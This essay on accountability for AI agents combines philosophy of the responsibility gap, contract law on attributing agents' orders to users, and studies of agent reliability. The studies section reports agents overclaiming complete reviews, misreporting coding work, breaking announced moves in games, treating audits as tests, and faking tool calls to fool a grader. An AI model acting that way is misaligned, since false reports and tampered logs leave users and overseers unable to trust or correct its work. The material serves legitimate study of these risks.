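Checking a sample is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. If one seal in ten is faulty, a random sample of 20 will include at least one faulty seal about 88% of the time. If one in 100 is faulty, it will do so only about 18% of the time. The water company can pay to test again whether the seals are within tolerance, but no measurement today can establish that an inspection took place last Tuesday. The claim that "this batch passed inspection" is partly about the past, so to verify it the company needs a trustworthy record or witness.

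### The responsibility gap

If the accountable party need not be the signer, the manufacturer can be accountable for what its agent signs. Some philosophers doubt that this would be fair. In 2004, Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody can justly be held responsible.

Matthias argues that responsibility requires control, which means a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through a manual that states what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither maker nor user can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an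 executive for half an hour, causing a missed meeting that costs a lot of money. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The error also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to abandon such machines, so society has to face the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which no user, developer or deployer fully controls. An agent's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, the user's request, the text it has generated so far, and whatever its tools and other agents send back. The difficulty therefore arises even for an agent whose model never changes after release.

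Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about war crimes. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of this risk, or if the aircraft has learned to choose for itself, just as parents are not responsible for grown children who have left home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery, but the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

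The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, confine it or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for a commander to control them but cannot bear full responsibility. Because somebody must be responsible for deaths in a just war, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

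Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that nobody is to blame for some of these harms, as with other accidents, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. On this view, the task is to build machines with an acceptable level of risk. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and say it distracts from "control gaps", where an agent's actual control differs from the control it ought to have. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the problem to the older problems of group responsibility and harm to which many people contribute. If that is correct, the false inspection statement raises no questions beyond those the sunken ferry raised.

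Others accept that the gap exists and try to fill it. Da Silva reports Daniel Tigard's suggestion that practices such as giving reasons can deal with some apparent gaps, but replies that an explanation doesn't obviously help when people want redress. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists further proposals, including vicarious responsibility, where people answer for machines they are morally entangled with. It then proves that accountability is impossible for groups of people and agents that meet certain formal conditions, a result that would matter to the water company only if the manufacturer and its agent met them.

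The distinction between moral responsibility and legal liability, which Matthias mostly sets aside, matters a lot for commercial attestations. Blaming the manufacturer for an error nobody could have predicted may well be unfair, but making the manufacturer pay, as with the order for seals, is much easier to justify. Employers already pay for many mistakes by employees that they did nothing to cause, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. By 2023, Matthias was emphasizing power. According to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), Matthias thought that society could not close the gap without taking on the largest technology firms and people whose wealth lets them disregard the rules.

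Sparrow's argument about war is also hard to apply to pump seals, because it depends on the respect owed to people who are killed and on the need for somebody to deserve punishment. The water company mainly wants its station repaired and the failure explained. If the flood killed someone, though, their family could reasonably want more than compensation, and the lack of anyone to hold responsible would matter again.

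Courts sometimes find a person to hold responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, in the first fatal collision between a pedestrian and a self-driving car. Many philosophers treated it as a responsibility gap. The human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The plea settled legal responsibility, but it doesn't show that the driver had the most control over what the car did.

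### Three rules the argument might support

A complete ban on machine attestation assumes that only the signer can be accountable, so a person or company cannot answer for what a machine signs. Its defenders must also explain why weighing machines and checkable proofs are acceptable. They can say that these produce readings and evidence, not attestations, but then an agent may produce them too, and the ban mostly controls what people call them. The ban would still have some value if it stopped a manufacturer from presenting a program's output as a human inspector's opinion.

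A more moderate rule would allow machine attestation only with an accountable person or company behind it. This assumes that the relying party can find the backer, that the backer can pay or otherwise face consequences, and that the backer has enough influence over the agent for those consequences to improve its work. The backer need not read every statement. Matthias points out that requiring an expert to confirm each result can defeat the purpose of a machine, as with a cancer-detection system built for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. A hospital could still agree to answer for the system's errors.

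Requiring a human signature may even make things worse if it hides how little the signer knew. Hill describes an executive who approves a recommendation after an analyst, an AI system and a manager have each passed it along. All three do competent work, but the doubts and assumptions in the original analysis are lost along the way, so the executive is formally accountable for the decision but lacks the grounds for it. Likewise, if a human signs inspection statements all day on the agent's advice, the water company has somebody to sue but little more reason to think the seals are sound.

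The most permissive rule would let an agent attest wherever someone has shown it to be reliable. Adopting this rule means assuming that the tests resemble the real cases, that the error rate stays steady when the provider updates the agent or a supplier tries to trick it, and that relying parties can absorb the remaining losses. Matthias objects that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. That is true, but the water company may be asking whether to install the seals, and a low error rate is good evidence for that decision if someone other than the agent's seller has measured it.

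## How reliably agents keep promises and report their work

Several groups of researchers measured agents' error rates in 2026, mostly with chat assistants and with coding agents, which write and check software. The rates ranged from under 5% to well over half, depending on the model and the task. None of the experiments involved pump seals, so a supplier or a water company would have to judge which experiment most resembles its own situation.

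### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

Tang and colleagues measured how often chat assistants make empty commitments. They put together 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent, and sent each one to models in five setups. The first setup had no tools. The second had basic tools, such as a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets a model act later. The other three each added one tool that does: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

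Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, were tested with no tools and no information about the system they were running on. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done it in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. With a scheduler, the rate fell to 14.8%, since the models could now set the reminders they promised.

Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked. When it had a scheduler, it set up the task in 34.8% of replies and often asked for details first. In 5,860 replies across all setups, it never claimed to have done something it hadn't.

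GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own. Two people labelled a sample of the open models' replies and found that the grader had marked too many as failures. Tang and colleagues calculate that the 45.9% would still be at least 31.5% if every such disagreement were resolved in the models' favour.

The result also depends on the mix of requests. Real chat logs contained almost no requests of this kind, so the researchers wrote about half the set from templates. Without tools, the small models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, but on only 19% of requests to monitor something. They failed on 26% of requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

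The researchers tried three fixes. The one that took the least computation was a short paragraph of facts in the model's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. They went further with a "capability card", which they used to instruct the model to call the right tool immediately or tell the user that it couldn't help. The fix that took the most computation was a checker that read each finished reply and made the model rewrite any that failed.

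| Fix, applied to the small models | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in refusals of requests the scheduler could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Paragraph of facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Checker and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The facts helped only when the model had no useful tool. In those cases the card worked much better, but it also made models decline to set reminders they could have set. The checker scored best, though its scores are somewhat inflated because it both chose which replies to rewrite and graded the results. It also never sets a missing reminder. The user learns that no reminder is coming, which is better than a false promise, but still has to remember to pay the rent without one.

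### Promises that models break in games

An agent that can keep a promise may still break it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play six classic games from economics. Each model read that it had publicly announced a move, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose its actual move in private.

In one game, three players start with five tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so each token returns only half a token to the player who contributed it. A player who announced a contribution of five tokens ends up 2.5 tokens better off by keeping them all, and the other two players end up worse off.

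On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of situations, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study covered every possible announcement, so a player that ignored its own announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, or about 67% on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%. The models may therefore have mostly worked out a good move and played it with little regard for their announcements, rather than setting out to break them.

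Shi and colleagues also sorted each deviation by whom it helped or harmed, assuming the other players kept their word. In the three-player games, roughly half of all deviations helped the model without harming the group. About a quarter were selfish, helping the model but harming the group. Around 15% harmed both, and the remaining 6% or so harmed the model but helped the group. When a selfish deviation was available, the models took one 38.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for deviations that helped the model without harming the group.

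Deviating from an announced plan is sometimes harmless. In one of the games, everyone's reward on a joint project depends on whoever makes the least effort. If the others have announced an effort of two, a player who announced five can drop to two without making anyone worse off. But some deviations are harmless only if one player makes them. In another game, one volunteer is enough to prevent a large loss for everybody, but if all the players who said they would volunteer rely on each other to do it, they all lose.

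The experiment's main limit is that the researchers instructed the models to maximise their own final payout, so a model that kept every announcement would have disobeyed its instructions. The researchers also assigned the announcements and set no penalty for breaking them. The 56.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents break promises in general. It is more informative about an agent whose principal has told it to get the lowest price and has said nothing about keeping its word, although a real supplier can refuse to deal with that agent again.

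The models rarely mentioned that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 of their explanations for signs of awareness, and most scored low. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed without mentioning it. Still, a company that searches its agent's reasoning for words like "deceive" would probably miss most broken promises.

Doing well on one part of promising doesn't guarantee doing well on another. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely promised the impossible, but in the simulated office it usually dropped its promises on the word of a colleague with no authority.

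### Reviews that agents did not finish

The experiment closest to the inspection statement is in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave coding agents a folder of 100 to 519 files, in which they had planted one to four defects, and asked for a one-page report. One task was a security audit of a billing service, and another was to decide whether a set of mathematical proofs was ready for sign-off. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, and nothing in it encouraged cheating.

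Twelve models did each of the five tasks 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers recorded everything each agent opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file, which is a generous standard. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the record.

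| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it made a false claim or didn't mention the unopened files. The agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to check those files.

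For a relying party, the more useful measure is the share of claims of complete review that were true, which was at most 47%. The agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they claimed completeness after every complete review, only 366 of 775 claims would have been true.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they can share the work. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects that the agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

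An agent can open a file without properly inspecting it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to sign off, in some runs it corrected the faulty step when restating it, didn't note the change, and approved the proof. In those runs, the model also reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that it may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given. An agent that knows what a good pump seal looks like could plausibly make the same mistake when inspecting one.

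These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The researchers used only five tasks, and made them large and intricate partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. An agent that checks one measurement against one tolerance has much less reason to skip steps.

### Reports from real projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports of ordinary work from conversations that software developers had chosen to record and share, and compared each report with the log of what the agent did. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. The paper's accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about one in five checkable claims was false or unsupported.

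The 37% could be too low, because the researchers didn't count a claim against the agent if they couldn't tell from the log whether it was true. The figure may also not apply to companies' private projects, since the developers were early adopters working on public code.

Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Agents more often did real work that fell short of the claim than made something up entirely.

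In one case, an agent worked on a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a software project. A contributor had made the changes on a branch (a line of work) in a personal copy of the project, and the pull request tracked that branch. The changes conflicted with the main project. The agent merged the two versions, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done".

The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the agent's report. The agent checked which branch the pull request was following and uploaded the work again under the expected name, but the pull request didn't change. The agent then discovered that it had been uploading to the main project instead of the contributor's copy. It uploaded the merged version to the copy and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to that version and had no conflicts.

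The agent had completed the merge and the tests had passed before it reported "Done", so a reviewer who checked only the tests would have accepted the report. But the work did not match what the user had asked for. In another case, an agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy when the health check had examined the old version. For the pump manufacturer, the equivalent would be attaching a genuine inspection result to the wrong batch.

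Such mistakes take time to sort out even when someone catches them. In the challenged cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. The user in the pull request case could see the conflicts on a screen, but the water company would find out about the seals only when they leaked.

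### Whether newer models do better

On some tests, agents clearly do report their work reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes how the models behaved in testing. It puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a guide for engineering teams by Digital Applied (2026).

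Yet when Smyth and colleagues tested Fable 5, among other models, it falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its runs. Both figures can be right because they come from different tasks, but a relying party who had seen only the 4.6% would have badly misjudged the model's reliability on the security audit.

Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models were no more honest about reviews they hadn't finished, but some of them finished more reviews. Fable 5 covered every file in 47% of runs, compared with 25% for Claude Sonnet 5, and its reports were misleading in 40% of all runs, compared with 62%. People who receive the reports benefit from that improvement even if the model is no more honest.

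Training aimed at stopping models from making false claims about their work hasn't eliminated the problem. OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. One possible reason is that claiming to have finished a long task takes much less work than finishing it, so any grader that checks only the final report will sometimes reward a false claim.

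The developers acknowledge the problem in their own documents. OpenAI listed overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work, and Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and its customer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice on what to do when the model stops before the work is done. This suggests that the problem persists, but doesn't show how common it is.

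An agent's honesty can also depend on what its principal wants. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The review experiments used neutral prompts, so the water company can't learn from them what an agent would sign if the manufacturer instructed it to push for shipping the batch.

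Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to have treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. If models are more careful when they think they are being tested, their error rates will be higher in ordinary use than in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in the company's tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

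### The missing comparison with people

The studies of empty promises, games, file reviews and coding reports compare models with each other, not with people. That is a serious gap, because the usual alternative to an agent's signature is a person's, and people also sign for things they haven't read. Researchers could fill it without much difficulty by paying software contractors to review the same 519 documents, logging which ones they open, and comparing the logs with the contractors' reports.

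Without such a study, the results can't show that a human inspector would be more truthful than an agent. Anyone who wants to restrict inspection statements to humans therefore needs evidence about human inspectors or another argument, such as that humans can be penalized. The results do show that an agent's claim to have done something is weak evidence that it did, at least for long and tedious tasks.

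### From an average to a particular statement

Suppose the water company learns that 5% of the manufacturer's inspection statements are false, and it is using one statement to decide whether to install the seals. The chance that this particular statement is false may differ from 5%.

Suppose the agent signed 1,000 statements last year. Its camera was working for 950 of the batches, and all of those statements were true. The camera was offline for the other 50, but the agent signed anyway, and those statements were false. The overall error rate was 5%, but that wasn't the chance that any particular statement was false, because each statement's truth depended entirely on whether the camera was working. The water company can't tell which statements are false because all 1,000 have the same wording, but anyone with the camera's log could do so in seconds.

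The models in the experiments showed similar differences. Grok-4.6 covered every file in 18 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in eight, so at most 69% of its claims of a complete review were true. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22 such claims, all false. But Grok also skipped files without mentioning it in 54 runs. To judge a report, a reader would have needed to know which model wrote it and to treat Grok's silence about coverage as a warning.

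Information about a particular claim can make it much easier to judge whether the claim is faithful. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the agent's work. About one in five claims was unfaithful overall, but the share was about 91% among claims the detector flagged and about 3% among the rest. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while a simpler check, in which the same underlying model just looked for them, caught 60%.

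The detector needs the log, but a relying party outside the company usually receives only the statement. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report identify the exact version of the work it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. A report on the seals might list a batch number, the gauge used, a file of 2,000 measurements and a note that nobody tested the seals under pressure. The water company could then check the parts that matter to it and ask about the rest.

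A log is useful only if the agent can't tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents expected a grader to read the records of their actions. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The measurement file for the seals should therefore go directly from the gauge to storage that the agent has no permission to edit.

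## How contract law binds the users of software agents

A supplier deciding whether to ship 2,000 seals needs to know whether the manufacturer will owe $40,000 once they arrive, not how often the manufacturer's agent makes mistakes. Lawyers have dealt with this question for decades, because companies' computers were trading with each other long before anyone built an agent on a language model. In the 1990s, UNCITRAL was already discussing electronic data interchange, in which one company's computer sends orders directly to another's.

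A contract normally requires each side to express its agreement, and it isn't obvious that a company agrees to an order that none of its people has seen. Legislators addressed this by treating a program's actions as those of whoever uses it.

### Two American statutes

The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Its Section 14 sets out what "electronic agents" can do, and the version in force in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*) is typical.

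Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". If the supplier's software accepts the order overnight, the companies can have a contract before anyone at either one has seen the order. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. If a sales clerk at the supplier is free to refuse the order but clicks "accept", knowing that this will complete the deal, the clerk binds the supplier to the manufacturer. The same rule covers online shopping, where a person buys from the seller's program.

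Section 14 doesn't change which law governs the terms of the contract. The order for seals still falls under the law on the sale of goods, including its rules on quality and late delivery. So the section removes only one objection to the contract, that no human took part. If the companies disagree over whether the order was for rubber or silicone seals, a court will read the agents' messages much as it would read letters.

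Section 14 also doesn't identify the party to the contract. UETA addresses that in section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' official comment gives an example similar to the seals, in which a company programs its computer to order goods within set parameters when stock falls. When the computer issues a purchase order in the company's name, the order is the company's own. The example is less helpful if the computer goes outside its parameters, which is much more likely with an AI agent than with a stock program from 1999.

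New York companies can rely on the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), which covers interstate and foreign commerce. Its provision on electronic agents, 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), prevents a court from denying effect to a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent helped to form, create or deliver it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

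E-SIGN requires attribution but doesn't explain how to establish it, so a court has to look to other law. The manufacturer installed the purchasing agent, gave it an account and told it to buy parts, which should be enough to establish attribution. But if a fraudster set up a different agent and had it send orders under the manufacturer's name, E-SIGN wouldn't help the supplier collect from the manufacturer, because only the name connects the manufacturer to the fraudster's software.

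The provision covers "other records" as well as contracts, so nobody could dismiss the inspection statement merely because software produced it.

### The United Nations model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting covers similar ground but was written with AI in mind. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and that December the UN General Assembly recommended that all countries consider it when revising their laws on electronic commerce. It has no legal force until a country enacts it, so a supplier has to start with its own country's statutes. By 2024, more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and they can easily add the new rules as a supplement.

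Article 5 of the Model Law prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract "on the sole ground" that no natural person reviewed the steps that formed it. The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as most agents built on language models do. Because of the word "sole", a court can still refuse for other reasons. If a manufacturer and a supplier had agreed that a named buyer must approve every order above $25,000, a court could refuse to enforce a $40,000 order placed without that approval.

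Under Article 7 of the Model Law, which covers attribution, the user is responsible only if the parties have not agreed on a procedure, so the manufacturer and the supplier can write their own. They might agree that any order signed with a certain cryptographic key counts as the manufacturer's. The procedure can also be part of the rules of a marketplace that both companies have joined. It covers the messages that led to a contract and those that came after.

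Without a procedure, a court has to find the person with "the strongest link" to the action. UNCITRAL's guide lists several things it might consider:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
- who benefits from the action
- what kind of contract it is
- what is customary in the trade or between the parties

In the purchase of seals, these all point to the manufacturer. They could point to different parties if a marketplace ran one purchasing agent for a hundred small workshops, because the marketplace would choose the settings but the workshops would get the seals. Article 7 leaves the law of agency in place, so a court could also find that the marketplace used the software on the workshops' behalf.

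The manufacturer can't avoid attribution by showing that the order was unexpected. But attribution doesn't determine whether the manufacturer must pay. The ordinary rules on mistake still apply, and countries that adopt the Model Law's optional article 8 also have a rule on unexpected actions. Attribution also doesn't determine whether the manufacturer has a claim against the agent's provider. If a fault in the software caused the order, the manufacturer may owe the supplier $40,000 but be able to recover some of it from the provider.

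Article 10 applies when somebody breaks a rule or a contract. Suppose the agent's order was fine, but the manufacturer's payment software stalls and the supplier still hasn't received the money after 30 days. The manufacturer is in breach, and it can't use the software as an excuse. UNCITRAL's drafters first considered requiring whoever operates an automated system to make sure it complies with the law. They dropped the idea because the operator may be an outside company that isn't a party to the contract, and focused on the parties instead.

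The Model Law doesn't give the supplier a right to know that it is dealing with software. The drafters considered a duty to disclose this but left it to other laws, partly because they didn't want separate contract laws for people and machines. A supplier that wants to know can ask for disclosure in its own contract terms.

### Tool or legal agent

The statutes hold the user to the order without settling the software's legal status. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), Deborah DeMott, the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, rejects what the term "electronic agent" suggests, that the software is an agent in the legal sense, like an employee who buys parts for the company.

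DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", according to *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), Mik's review of DeMott's article. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty, and needs its own assets because it can be liable to the principal and to outsiders. Software isn't a person, so it can't enter this relationship. On this view, that holds however independently the software works, because legal personhood comes from legislation, not technical complexity.

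For the order of seals, the manufacturer will often owe the same $40,000 on either view. The differences appear when something has gone wrong.

| Question | If the software is a tool | If it were a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does an order above the agent's spending limit bind the manufacturer? | Usually, as its own message, unless a rule on mistake or unexpected actions applies | Generally only if the manufacturer led the supplier to believe the agent could place it, or later approved it |
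| Does the manufacturer know what the software has read? | Not automatically | Yes, if the facts are material to the agent's job |
| Whom can the manufacturer pursue for its losses? | The provider, if their contract or other law allows it | The agent as well, for breach of its duties |
| Whom can the supplier sue if the order doesn't bind the manufacturer? | Perhaps the provider | The agent, for claiming authority it didn't have |

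The tool view can therefore be stricter for the manufacturer on spending limits. A human buyer who exceeds a secret limit may bind the company only through apparent authority, which rests on what the company led others to believe. If the software is a tool, the excessive order is a message the manufacturer sent, like a letter with a misprinted quantity. The agency view also offers less than it seems to, because the claims it gives the manufacturer and the supplier (last two rows) are against an agent that has no money.

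The row on knowledge could matter more in practice. Suppose the supplier sends 300 pages of technical documents before the sale, and one line warns that the seals fail above 8 bar. The manufacturer's pumps run at 10 bar. Its agent processes the documents and places the order, but no employee reads them. When the seals burst, the manufacturer complains that nobody told it about the limit.

Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing the facts its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Applying that rule here would make the manufacturer's complaint much weaker. DeMott thinks the rule could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal effects of AI agents' opacity, but warns that it could also treat those who develop or deploy an agent as knowing everything material it had processed or inferred. Mik is wary of applying the rule to software, because courts developed it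 for what people know, and what a neural network "knows" is difficult to extract from its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

What the agent read on the job is different from what its model learned in training, though. A log can show that the agent opened the page with the warning, without anyone examining the model's weights. Holding the manufacturer to everything the model had learned about rubber in training would be much less reasonable. A court could charge the manufacturer with knowledge of only the documents the agent received for the job. That might still be harsh, given how often coding agents missed defects in files they had opened, but the manufacturer chose to have software read its messages. Under the tool view, the manufacturer couldn't ignore those messages either, because under UETA a company can receive an electronic message even if no individual is aware of it.

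DeMott doesn't reject agency law entirely, and suggests that apparent authority could help outsiders hold someone liable when an AI agent departs from its instructions. Mik objects that this is redundant, since the user of a tool is liable for it anyway. Apparent authority also assumes that the outsider sees the agent and its user as separate parties. A customer who deals with a retailer's shopping bot probably thinks of it as the retailer. A Canadian tribunal similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. When two AI agents deal with each other, perhaps nobody has any belief about authority.

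Other scholars use agency law more as a guide to what can go wrong. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on it and on the economics of delegation to identify familiar problems: agents have information their principals lack, exercise discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt argues that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways people struggle to interpret. For example, a purchasing manager who reviews the ten orders a human buyer places each week might be unable to review ten thousand placed by a software agent.

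Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that, because of how programs interact, companies can control an AI agent in ways they may not be able to control a human one. For example, a payment system can reject any order above $25,000, however persuasive the agent's reasons. They also oppose giving AI agents legal personhood and would hold humans responsible for what the agents do.

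The disagreement is therefore narrower than the labels suggest. Agency law raises useful questions for a company deciding how much discretion to give its software and what the software should report. The tool view is the better basis for deciding who pays for the seals, because it can extend liability to the manufacturer without first treating the software as a person.

### An accountable user

On both views, the supplier's claim is against a person or company. Contract law requires the user to be accountable, not the machine. American law has allowed this arrangement for more than 25 years, and the slogan attributed to IBM would forbid it if applied to contracts.

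Attributing an agent's contract to its user gives the supplier a claim against the user, but the supplier can't collect if nobody can find the user or the user is bankrupt. Suppliers run the same risk with human buyers and manage it with credit checks or by asking for payment in advance.

The water company is in a weaker position than the supplier because it wasn't a party to the contract for the seals. UNCITRAL limited the Model Law to forming and performing contracts, leaving other liability aside. If the seals leak, the water company would have to rely on its own contract for the pumps or on negligence law. A court may well use similar reasoning to attribute the inspection statement to the manufacturer, but it would then have to decide whether the manufacturer owed the water company a duty of care in making it.

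Holding the user responsible is also easier to justify when the user is a manufacturer than when the user is a consumer. A manufacturer can test its software, negotiate with the provider and insure itself. A consumer who lets a phone app reorder washing powder can do little beyond changing the settings the provider offers. The Model Law deals with this difference by leaving consumer protection law in place, so a country can enact the Model Law and still restrict the use of agents in consumer sales.

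In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Like the Model Law, the rules start by attributing an assistant's acts to the person who uses it, but consumers keep the protection of consumer law. In the European Union, a person who buys goods online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. If that right also covers purchases by an assistant, a consumer can undo many bad orders without proving that the software made a mistake.

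Courts don't have to follow the institute's rules, which are proposals, and its business terms of May 2026 are a draft. The manufacturer and the supplier could still copy terms like these into their own agreement, which is how UNCITRAL hopes companies will settle questions of attribution.

### When a merchant refuses the agent

An agent can bind its user only if the other party is willing to deal with it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is about whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent shop on a site whose owner objects.

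Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account and buy things at the user's direction. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. It alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that its use violated Amazon's terms. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

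The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on August 4. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant can't be that party because it is "a tool, not a person". On the facts before the court, the users reached Amazon through their own computers, so it was the users who accessed Amazon, not Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

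This resembles DeMott's view of the software and UNCITRAL's rule of attribution, but the judges limited their ruling. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant on other grounds, such as tort, and did not decide whether a purchase by the assistant binds the user.

Treating the user as the one who acts puts the user at a disadvantage when a site's rules prohibit agents, because the user is then the one who breaks those rules by sending one. A footnote in the opinion says that Amazon can still control how customers use its site through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's post, adds in a comment there that Amazon might bring claims against users under various legal theories.

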